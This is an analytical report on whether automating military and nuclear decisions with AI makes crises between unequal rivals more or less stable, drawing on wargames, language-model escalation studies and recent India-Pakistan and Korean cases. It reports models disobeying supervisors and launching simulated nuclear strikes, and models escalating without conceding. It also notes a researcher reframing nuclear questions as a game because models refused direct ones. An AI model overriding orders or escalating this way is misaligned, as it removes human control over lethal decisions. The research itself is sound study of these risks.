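One game set the same human team against both people and a machine. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a simulated Taiwan Strait crisis that George Mason University ran in December 2023. GPT-4, an OpenAI model far behind current ones, and a group of people each played a committee of the US National Security Council in the same scenario. A human team playing China responded to each of them separately.

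The human council threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly recommended diplomacy and defensive measures. China backed down against the human council, but against GPT-4 it attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. The human council had decided not to use force to defend those islands, but its other actions seem to have convinced the China team that the United States was willing to fight.

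The war in the mixed pair was deliberate, so it was a failure of deterrence rather than of crisis stability. The China team attacked because it expected little resistance, not because it feared an American first strike. The game suggests that a cautious machine can also be dangerous if the rival sees its caution as weakness.

Jaffer and Jones point out serious limits. The game ran only once, Americans played China, and the China team was not fully separate from the human council. GPT-4 also did not answer some questions. Human players as cautious as GPT-4 might also have lost to the same China team, so the result does not show that automation itself made the difference.

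### How reliable are wargames?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), the analysts Dustin League and William Dawson discuss problems with using wargames as scientific evidence. Most wargames have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, including the players' backgrounds and how they feel on the day. League and Dawson add that games give players a strong bias towards action. People who have set aside a day to manage a crisis may be reluctant to spend it waiting, even when waiting is the best policy.

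This bias is less of a problem when comparing versions of a game than when predicting real wars. If it makes every group more aggressive to the same degree, the difference between the groups can still be informative. But it would distort a test of unequal automation if it affected the groups differently. For example, a team that waits while its rival's machines act might become especially impatient.

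Players also know that nobody will die, which could make them more willing to use nuclear weapons than real leaders would be. Even so, only 9% of the teams in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* used them in the second scenario, after an invasion. Unlike a survey, a long game gives researchers a record of players' reasoning, such as the written plans in which vulnerable teams explained why they wanted to automate.

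### A game that would test the question

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more investment in experimental wargames about AI and nuclear risk. A direct test of unequal automation would need three versions of the same game, with neither side, one side or both sides automating a particular decision, such as when a fleet's air defences fire. Two teams with identical forces would play each other in every version. Both teams would need to be human, because a game against a scripted rival, which feels no fear, cannot test reciprocal fear.

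The organisers would have to assign each team's level of automation, because players might all choose to keep a human in the loop, as they did in Keating's game. Real software would fire under fixed rules in real time, so that one side really was faster. Each team would know how automated its rival was, to separate the effect of a gap in automation from the effect of uncertainty, which CSIS studied. Every game would include the same false alarm at the same point.

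The researchers would record separately whether a team attacked because it expected an attack and whether the false alarm led to shooting. Preemptive attacks should be most common when only one side is automated if relative speed makes a first strike attractive, or when both sides are automated if absolute speed matters more. Repeating the games with software that responds more mildly would show whether the result depends on the machines' rules.

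The main obstacle is the number of players needed. Suppose 20% of games end in war in one version and 40% in another. Researchers would need about 80 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With five players on each team, that is about 2,400 people, roughly four times the 580 who took part in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. With 580 players, researchers could run only 19 games of each version and could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 20% against 65%.

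Using one player on each side would reduce the number of players to about 480 but would remove the group discussion that shapes many real decisions. Language models could play far more games at little cost. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the models' choices with those of 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China.

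## How do language models behave in simulated crises?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could affect a crisis by making a government's decisions or, much more plausibly, by advising the people who make them. Researchers have tested both roles in simulated crises. Most of these games test both-automated pairs, with models playing every side, and a few test mixed pairs by setting people against a model. No published study appears to run the same game with all three kinds of pair, so comparisons have to draw on games with different rules.

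### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models in simulated crises among eight invented countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. One model played all eight countries in each run, so the results cannot show how people and machines would interact.

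In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 experts, up from 107 in an earlier version of the paper. The experts worked in 48 teams, advising the US president during a simulated crisis with China near Taiwan. OpenAI's models played the same game separately, so this study did not test people against models either. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only 10 and the newer GPT-4o on 9.

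The characteristics of the people being simulated had almost no effect on the models' decisions. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. Orders had more effect, though not always the intended one. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities of protecting American lives, limiting damage to the fleet and avoiding escalation.

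### Three models in a nuclear crisis

The most detailed study of both-automated pairs is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. A turn went as follows:

1. Each model wrote an assessment of the situation and of its rival.
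2. It predicted the rival's next move.
3. It announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match.
4. Occasionally, the program replaced the chosen action with a more escalatory one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.
5. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time.

The models chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. The table converts Payne's percentages into counts. Each model appears 14 times because a game it plays against itself counts twice.

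| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The first column may overstate actual use. It appears to include every action that Payne ranked above tactical use, and one of those is only a threat of strategic attack.

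Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but the accident rule turned its choice into all-out war in two games. It had chosen to issue a final nuclear warning in one and to begin an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The random errors were catastrophic because GPT-5.2 had already deliberately escalated so far.

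No model chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession, even when it was losing. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts upwards. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a shorter account of the study, Payne adds that the models expressed little horror at all-out war, although the game had reminded them of its consequences.

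Even so, two automated rivals did not always escalate. In a scenario about a threatened alliance, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played the scenario only once, but the contrast suggests that the choice of model can matter as much as automating both sides.

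### What a deadline changes

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its appearances in scenarios with a deadline, but in only one of six without one. It won six games with a deadline and lost all four games against other models without one. If the appearances were independent, a split in nuclear use at least this sharp would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000. They were not fully independent, and the scenarios with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne cannot attribute the whole change to time pressure.

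Payne's deadlines set a final turn for the game but did not give the models less time to think. A player on the last turn has no later move to fear, whereas a real government that fires at the last minute still faces retaliation. The effect of the deadlines may therefore come partly from the way the game ends. This makes the result weaker evidence that a model that was restrained in calm tests might become aggressive when time is short, which would worry a state whose rival can act faster.

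### Can better instructions prevent escalation?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that alarming results partly reflect careless use of the models. They ran a simplified version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. They then tried two simple changes.

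Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%, from the original 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times across ten games. Adding 50 words of advice from research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%.

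Low temperature makes a model more predictable, which helps only if its most likely answer is mild. The instruction to consider de-escalation is more promising, but Elbaum and Panter gave it to every country, and real rivals might not both use it. In the loop model of flash wars, an incident died out quickly when both sides softened their replies, but slowly when only one did.

League and Dawson found a similar sensitivity to instructions in an all-AI game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, and they did so again after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict escalated to nuclear use. They suggest that escalation may come from the game's objectives, not from the model's disposition.

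They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. If none of a version's three runs ended in war, for example, the true rate of war could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The players also described their moves freely, which might have made compromise easier than in Payne's game, where players chose from a menu. But if League and Dawson are right, the danger is still practical, because a government would presumably give its system a goal, and winning the dispute is an obvious one.

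### People against a model

George Mason University's two exercises are the clearest tests of rivals that automate to different degrees. In the Taiwan Strait game described by Jaffer and Jones, China attacked only when it faced GPT-4, which was more cautious than the human council. Late in the game, however, GPT-4 responded to a Chinese build-up by signalling that the United States might escalate. Jaffer and Jones could not explain the change. GPT-4 also mostly kept its initial priorities, while the human council shifted its attention to larger strategic goals.

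In November 2025, the university reversed the roles. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced a version of ChatGPT that played Russia. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and five turns covered about 24 hours of the crisis. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coast guard ships, a complaint to the United Nations, an oil export ban, staged media footage and covert underwater operations.

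The model kept up this pressure but stayed below the threshold of open conflict, and it never made a nuclear threat. Specialists on Russia found it too logical and measured. It behaved this way partly because the organisers had told it to count the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home against each option. With a different scoring rule, the model might have played Russia more recklessly.

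Some attachés reported that the speed of the model's replies put them under constant pressure and made them keep reassessing the risk of escalation. They also struggled to work out the purpose of the model's moves, because it gave only brief reasons for them. These reactions fit the fear that when one state automates more than its rival, the pair suffers from both haste and misunderstanding. But the university ran the game only once, with no human team playing Russia for comparison, and a quick, secretive human opponent might have caused the same trouble.

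In both exercises the model behaved fairly cautiously and no nuclear war followed, a much calmer result than Payne's. This is weak evidence that mixed pairs are safer, because the models were older, the scenarios were milder, and neither game had an equivalent of Payne's accident rule.

### One model, three answers

GPT-5.2 was also tested in two studies in which models advised a state. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in the last round of a board game in which a launch guaranteed victory and the rival could not retaliate.

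| Study | Role of GPT-5.2 | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader in a game of many turns | Reached the level of tactical use in 64% of appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser answering a single question | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers on escalation |
| Touchent | Adviser told that its leaders expect to win | Launched in 93–100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |

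Part of the spread comes from differences in what was measured. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so a model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of games. That is still well below 64%, so the rest must come from other differences, such as the role, the stakes, the available options and how Payne counted.

In Touchent's game, a single sentence in the prompt could change how often a model launched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in which it was already winning and had no need to. That rose to 93% when Touchent told it to write out its analysis in English, but was 37% when the same English prompt told it to write the analysis in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent had presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when he asked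 directly about nuclear use, so these rates may be a poor guide to how models would respond to a real military staff.

Models' recommendations also depend on which country they advise. In Jensen's study, the eight models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in an average of 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, since some states do rely more on nuclear threats.

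In an informal test of newer models, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of its country's civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. The model struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China in the same scenario. Two states that both relied on this model would be equally automated, but only one would be likely to attack. Opus 5.5, another Claude model of the same generation, did not show this pattern, so a state could not assume that a finding about one model applied to another.

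### Leader or adviser?

A model that plays a leader must portray a character as well as solve a problem. Payne gave one side a risk-tolerant leader, and the models wrote about protecting their reputations and not looking weak. Some of their aggression may therefore come from role-play. A model that advises a staff usually has no character to portray, and people can reject its recommendations.

A model with control over weapons could also disobey orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations with 12 models in which some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. In a real force, such an unauthorised launch could start an accidental war. A model that only advises and has no access to weapons cannot start a war in this way.

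Language models are more likely to advise on nuclear use than to decide on it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scale AI, which developed the benchmark with CSIS, writes in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions at all. But a model's advice can influence a leader, especially one prone to automation bias. In Jensen's study, models seldom recommended nuclear use but recommended nuclear threats in 8–22% of answers on escalation, which could make such threats seem routine.

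The advice was also unstable. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear option 20% of the time and five officers ask it independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation. A careful staff would take the disagreement as a warning, but an officer who already favoured a threat could pass on the answer that supported it. Consistent advice was not necessarily restrained, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

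Models can also give people more options to consider. In Jaffer and Jones's game, GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans and a campaign against Chinese propaganda that the human council had overlooked. Council members said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas and often adopted them. A human council advised by GPT-4 might therefore have behaved differently from either council in the game.

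### What can these games show about war?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises through wargames, call it a "category error" to treat games played only by models as wargames. Wargames are meant to study human judgment, including how players argue, what they overlook and how they explain their choices afterwards, while games between models provide data about models. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that a model would capture how strange real people are, even if it could mirror human decisions.

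Panda and Reddie also find it unsurprising that models escalate. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. They voice their doubts in private, so a model trained on public texts would learn the threats but not the doubts.

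Payne instead suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline overcame that restraint. Rivera's results give this some support, since the one model without such training, GPT-4-Base, escalated most. The two explanations are compatible, because a model could learn aggressive strategy from its training texts and restraint from later human feedback. Neither explanation is easy to test without access to the models' training.

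Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position*, argue that no wargame involving language models should inform military planning or policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the use is safe. They worry, among other things, that when a model also decides what happens after each move, its choice of words can itself escalate the crisis. Rivera's game and Elbaum and Panter's both used a model to update the state of the world each day. Matlin and Riedl do approve of using such games to stress-test models that might influence decisions.

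Payne replies that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He values the games because models can play thousands of them, far more than people could. He thinks the games could help explore real crises once researchers have checked where models do and do not reason like people. League and Dawson add that AI is likely to inform real decisions, so wargames need to include it. They want researchers to run the games as controlled experiments, with enough repetitions to separate the effect of the model from that of the rules.

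The critics' objection is strongest when humans make the decisions in both states, because the model is then only a stand-in for a person. It is weaker when both states automate their decisions, since a state that relied on a language model would behave partly as that model does, though only a test of the actual system, with its real instructions and data, would show how it behaves. When one state relies on humans and the other on automation, researchers need evidence about both kinds of player and about how each interprets the other's actions, which a game between two models cannot provide.

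## Do smaller states and armed groups change the answer?

Most research on automation and crisis stability concerns the United States, Russia and China. Smaller rivals do not always fit the same pattern, because the weaker side may come closer to automatic launch than the stronger side. Armed groups also complicate the comparison, because a group with no nuclear weapons might start a war between two states that have them.

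### North Korea's automatic retaliation

Under a law North Korea passed in September 2022, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately," following a plan made beforehand, if an enemy attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the clause signals that killing Kim Jong Un would not prevent retaliation. South Korea and the United States have simulated such a decapitation strike in joint exercises.

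"Automatically" probably means that people, not a machine, would fire. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) interprets the clause as an order that Kim prepares in advance for officers to carry out against fixed targets from fixed sites. Under the law, a nuclear command organisation whose members Kim appoints also helps him make and execute the decision. The people involved, however, are probably meant to transmit the plan without reconsidering it.

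Kim's alternatives to a standing order carry political risks. If he named a successor to take over the decision, that person could become a rival. If he let generals decide, he would have to trust them, and he has replaced senior commanders far more often than his father or grandfather did. A standing order avoids both problems. It also fits the hypothesis that states accept riskier arrangements when they doubt their ability to retaliate.

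North Korea's condition for launch looks broader than that of Russia's Perimeter system, where officers need confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions. The North Korean clause covers any attack that endangers nuclear command. South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan calls for precise conventional strikes on missile launchers and leaders, so a conventional war could meet North Korea's condition within hours.

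Invented numbers can illustrate what Kim gains and risks with a standing order. Suppose a strike on the leadership has a 60% chance of cutting him off before he can order nuclear retaliation. Without a standing order, the chance of retaliation is 40%. If officers would carry out a standing order half the time, the chance rises to 70%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance in any conventional war that officers mistake broken communications for an attack on nuclear command. If they carried out the order half the time in that case too, it would create a 5% chance of an unintended nuclear strike.

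38 North also points out that if Kim doubts the order would get through in wartime, he may feel pressure to use his weapons before he loses them.

### What has changed since 2022?

North Korea has since revised its constitution. Parliament approved the changes in March 2026, South Korea released the text in May, and North Korea published it in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate to the nuclear command organisation the authority to use them.

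Analysts disagree about how new this is. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls it North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command, and suggests that mobile launchers hiding in remote areas might lose contact with Kim and so fail to retaliate. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the constitutional article very probably only makes existing wartime plans public, and that the 2022 law already provided for delegated authority. A 2022 analysis on the same site had found nothing in that law about passing authority to a successor.

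The 2022 law already included automatic retaliation, though some news reports in May 2026 described it as a new rule. The sentence quoted in The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* is almost the same as the one in the law. The article also quotes the historian Andrei Lankov, who says the policy may be old but American and Israeli attacks on Iran's leaders were a "wake-up call" for North Korea.

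In April 2024, North Korea tested a command system that it called its "nuclear trigger". According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Pledges Nuclear Buildup*, the system lets the country switch rocket launchers from conventional to nuclear shells. This is not evidence that a machine can launch the weapons, but the switching could make a crisis less stable even without automation, because an enemy that destroyed rocket launchers in a conventional battle might also destroy part of the nuclear force.

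The clearest signs of North Korean interest in AI involve conventional weapons. In March 2025, according to DW, Kim watched tests of attack drones that state media called AI-enabled, and he said that uncrewed equipment and AI should be top priorities.

North Korea therefore shows that the weaker side may give up discretion over whether to launch, even if its technology is less advanced. It does not show that a gap in automation caused this. Kim evidently fears precise weapons that could kill him, and he would still fear them if South Korean officers planned every strike by hand.

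### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan share a long border, so a missile can arrive within minutes. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, which flew 124 km through Pakistani airspace before crashing near the town of Mian Channu. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers that distance in little more than three minutes. India attributed the launch to a technical malfunction.

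In an essay for CISS, a Pakistani research centre, the analyst Saima Sial argues that the result could have been catastrophic if Pakistan's warning and air-defence systems had been able to respond autonomously. That depends on what the systems could have done on their own. An automated battery that shot the missile down would have caused little harm and might have prevented some. The danger would have come from a system that could strike the launch site in India without human approval. People had time to treat one missile as a possible mistake, but we cannot tell how they would have treated ten.

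Sial also worries that better warning technology could lead India to adopt launch on warning. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but its defence minister said in 2019 that the promise was "subject to circumstances". At such short range, software could save only seconds or a few minutes, which makes launch on warning especially unattractive for a state that can retaliate later.

India has automated much of the coordination of its air defences. In April 2024, its army introduced Akashteer, a network that combines radar data and helps assign weapons to incoming threats. According to the trade publication DefStrat, the army had more than 100 of a planned 455 units by early 2025. DefStrat also reports that the air force's own network enabled "automated weapons release permissions" during the fighting of May 2025. This could mean either that software decided whether to fire or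 that it passed on an officer's permission more quickly.

Official claims about Akashteer need caution. India's Press Information Bureau says it decides and strikes faster than any other system in the world. *Akashteer didn't roar or flash* (Bhatt, 2025) reports a claim of 100% accuracy. Even if each interception had a 95% chance of success, the chance of stopping every drone in a group of 100 would be only 0.6%. The article also quotes an army major who supervised the system, which suggests that people were at least on the loop. In *AI on the Frontline*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps (2025) writes that India deployed Akashteer before it had fully settled the procedures for using it.

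### The fighting of May 2025

The May 2025 crisis was the worst direct violence between the two countries since their 1999 war in Kargil, according to Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. It was also their first aerial battle with drones, as CSIS's *What Led to the Recent Crisis Between India and Pakistan?* notes. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* and the Indian government's account give this sequence:

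1. Gunmen killed tourists in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan.
2. About two weeks later, on 7 May, India struck targets in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and in Punjab, Pakistan's political and military heartland.
3. That night, Pakistan sent drones against Indian bases in 15 places. India says that missiles were also involved and that its defences stopped the attack.
4. On 8 May, India attacked Pakistani radars and air defences, including a system at Lahore. Pakistan launched missiles and drones at 36 locations.
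5. The exchanges continued for two more days, and India hit more air-defence sites.
6. The two sides announced a ceasefire on 10 May, after diplomacy led mainly by the United States.

The main rounds took hours or days, although drones and automated defences were involved. That pace looks more like two governments choosing to escalate than like the machine-speed feedback loop of a flash war. But the case cannot show whether unequal automation made the crisis safer or more dangerous, because reliable information about how much Pakistan had automated is lacking. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) also warns that unprecedented disinformation still obscures what happened.

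The most worrying episode was India's strike on Nur Khan air base, just over a mile from the organisation that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. In a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld, the political scientist Christopher Clary said that Pakistan may have found the attack more dangerous than India intended. If so, the strike was close to inadvertent escalation, and slower machines would not have prevented it because the danger came from the choice of target.

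Attacks on radars are more clearly linked to automation. If Pakistan used the same radars to warn of nuclear attack, India could have disabled that warning while trying only to protect its own aircraft. A state that relied on automated warning would have to decide in advance what its software should do when data stopped arriving. There is no public evidence that this problem arose in 2025.

People may also have restrained the fighting in a way software would not. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes past de-escalation partly to "mutual confidence", the belief that neither side will force the other to choose between humiliation and nuclear war. A government could program such limits into its weapons, but its rival would need reason to believe they were there.

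### Why armed groups fit the model badly

In the two-state model, each side may attack because it fears losing its forces. But an armed group usually has no second-strike force to protect and few assets that an enemy can find. In Ellsberg's model, a player strikes first when the chance of being attacked exceeds a threshold. Suppose a group wants two states to fight, so that peace is worth 0 and a successful attack is worth 5. The threshold is then below zero, so the group attacks even if it is sure that nobody is about to attack it.

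The state facing the group also gains little from attacking quickly. Suppose the group has scattered its drones among garages and warehouses, so a first strike would reduce the state's losses only from 10 to 9. With peace worth 0, the state's threshold is 0.9. Faster software may help the state intercept drones, but it gives the state little reason to attack before it has good evidence.

Armed groups that govern territory and store thousands of rockets fit the model better, because they have assets to lose and may fear an attack much as a state does. How well the model fits a group therefore depends less on its legal status than on what it owns and whether its enemy can find those assets.

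When command is unclear, an armed group may also break a ceasefire that its leader sincerely wants. If five cells each have an independent 10% chance of ignoring the ceasefire, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. Autonomous weapons could make this worse, because a drone already launched, or hidden with instructions to attack later, may not receive an order to stop.

Such weapons don't have to be expensive. Kreps describes an American soldier who paired a reconnaissance drone with an attack drone during an exercise, without a formal directive or training for that tactic. She also describes military units adapting commercial or open-source AI outside official procurement. An armed group could do the same. A drone that flies to programmed coordinates needs no AI, though it is much less useful against moving targets. Armed groups have used remotely controlled and pre-programmed drones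 for years, but there is little public evidence that they have relied on drones that choose their own targets.

Armed groups have clearly triggered crises between states. The 2025 fighting followed an attack on civilians that required no automation. Autonomous drones therefore probably would not give such groups a wholly new power, although they could make attacks cheaper and harder to trace.

### Catalytic war

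In a catalytic war, a third party, such as an armed group or another state, draws two states into fighting each other. It could send a false signal to one state's sensors, break into a command network, or carry out an attack that the victim blames on its rival. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, James Johnson adds that a third party might spread false reports of missile launches or a nuclear explosion during a crisis.

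An automated defender could be easier to trigger. Consider a hypothetical group that launches a drone at one state from inside another:

1. The defender's radar traces the drone to the rival's territory.
2. Its software classifies the launch as an attack by the rival.
3. If the software has permission to strike launch sites, it fires back within seconds.
4. The rival did not launch the drone, so it sees an unprovoked attack.

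If the software is only allowed to intercept drones, the chain ends before step 3. A person who had to approve the return fire might also stop it, for example by asking why a state would begin a war with one drone.

Waiting to retaliate reduces mistakes only if investigators learn more about who attacked. Suppose they would blame the wrong state 40% of the time immediately after an anonymous attack, and that every six hours of work halves that error rate. A government that waits a day would then blame the wrong state 2.5% of the time, compared with 40% for a machine that retaliates at once.

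Real governments do not always use the time this way. In *One Year After Pahalgam*, Pervaiz (2026) writes that India quickly blamed groups based in Pakistan for the attack on the tourists, although it took two weeks to retaliate. Pakistan denied involvement. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* argues that international opinion on attribution has moved in India's favour, which may increase political pressure to react hastily next time. It is also unclear whether this was a catalytic crisis, because if Pakistan supported the attackers, as India says, they were acting for one of the rivals rather than as an independent third party.

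The response was slower in a more recent case. On 21 September 2026, a landmine wounded three South Korean soldiers in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, reports that an investigation found the mine was North Korean-made, but North Korea denied responsibility. Knowing who made a mine does not establish who placed it or when. A person can take that into account, but a program that treats an enemy-made weapon as proof of an enemy attack would not.

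People are also vulnerable to deception. During the crisis after the 2008 Mumbai attacks, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with military action. Sial writes that the hoax nearly brought the two states to war before officials identified it. The call would not have affected an air-defence computer, which does not take telephone messages as input. Cloned voices could make such hoaxes more convincing, so a third party could still provoke a catalytic war between two states that keep people in charge, by deceiving those people instead of computers.

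Johnson attributes India's retaliation against Pakistan in 2019 partly to an online disinformation campaign that terrorists ran after an attack in Kashmir. But the attack itself had already given India a reason to retaliate, during a heated election, so it is unclear how much the disinformation contributed.

### Which pair is easiest to provoke?

A third party can choose which rival to deceive, and this choice matters most when the two rivals automate to different degrees. Suppose a false signal has a 20% chance of causing an automated state to strike its rival, but a 2% chance of causing a human-run state to do so. If struck, an automated state hits back 90% of the time and a human-run state 50% of the time.

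| Invented case: chance that one false signal starts a war | Both-human pair | Mixed pair | Both-automated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party picks a target at random | 1% | 5.9% | 18% |
| Third party targets the state that is easier to trigger | 1% | 10% | 18% |

Choosing the target makes no difference in the equal pairs, because both states are equally easy to trigger. In the mixed pair it raises the risk from 5.9% to 10%, slightly above the midpoint between the two equal pairs. The mixed pair is still safer than the pair in which both sides automate, because the victim's human decision-makers may realise that the strike was a mistake. If people hit back as often as machines, the two pairs are equally dangerous.

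The ranking also depends on whether the false signal deceives machines more easily than people. If the third party forges a telephone call, the human-run state may be the easier target. No known war has started because a third party deceived an automated weapon, so it is uncertain which state would be easier to deceive.

### When allies automate unequally

A state with few automated forces may have a highly automated ally. Kreps reports that NATO officials at a base in Sicily acknowledged this mismatch. Member states are deploying AI-enabled systems, but each applies its own rules and confidence threshold. She imagines two allied teams with the same surveillance data, one of which fires as soon as the software recommends it while the other waits for a person to check.

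Kreps is mainly concerned with wasted effort and lost trust between allies, but the mismatch could also affect a crisis. Suppose one ally's rules lead it to fire at a harmless contact once in 100 times, and the other's once in 1,000. If each meets 100 harmless contacts, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 67%, compared with 18% if both used the stricter rules. A rival that blames the whole alliance for any attack therefore faces a risk close to the one the less careful ally poses alone, however cautious the other is.

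A less automated ally can also draw its patron into a war. Imagine that South Korean officers see signs of a North Korean missile launch and attack command posts under the Kill Chain plan. North Korean officers then carry out their standing order and strike targets that include American bases. The United States is now at war, although its own automated systems made none of these decisions. In this case, the allies would gain more from agreeing on when to attack command posts than from matching their software.

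Automation could make a patron's promise to help more believable. In *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, Han (2026) argues that North Korea's long-range missiles are meant to make Washington hesitate before defending South Korea. If American forces in the region responded automatically, hesitation would matter less. But the United States would lose the chance to hold back after a false alarm, and South Korea would be close to the fighting whether or not it agreed with the automated decision.

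In 1988, while the US Navy was protecting shipping in the Persian Gulf, the highly automated cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kreps, investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Iran did not respond with a wider attack on American forces. If an Iranian system had been programmed to retaliate for any aircraft lost near an American ship, the United States and the Gulf states it was protecting could have faced a war.

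Patrons can use automation in less dangerous ways. If a patron shares fast, reliable warning data, its partner may have less reason to fire early or to delegate authority in advance. The partner would still need to know how often the software is wrong. Kreps recommends that allies agree on what to do at each level of confidence and attach the same records, including the supporting evidence and model version, to every AI-assisted recommendation. She also suggests giving different units identical data during exercises to see where their responses differ. An alliance could then discover before a crisis that one member's officers would fire at a contact that another's would only track.

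## Can limits on automated launch work between unequal rivals?

Allies can compare their software because each wants the other's forces to work properly. Rivals have less reason to be open with each other, and most of their agreements about automation are short statements of principle.

### What have states agreed?

| Commitment | Whom it binds | What it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French statements | Each government, politically | Human control of actions critical to nuclear decisions | Nobody outside the government |
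| Biden–Xi affirmation, November 2024 | United States and China, politically | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | United States, as a statement of policy in law | Human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions | Congress |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nobody, legally | Human control of nuclear command systems | States may report voluntarily |
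| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | States that endorse it, politically | Testing, training, legal review and a way to switch systems off | Nobody |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | Human involvement in major military actions | No method announced |
| Geneva decision, November 2026 | States in the Geneva talks | Drafting rules on autonomous weapons by 2028 | Undecided |

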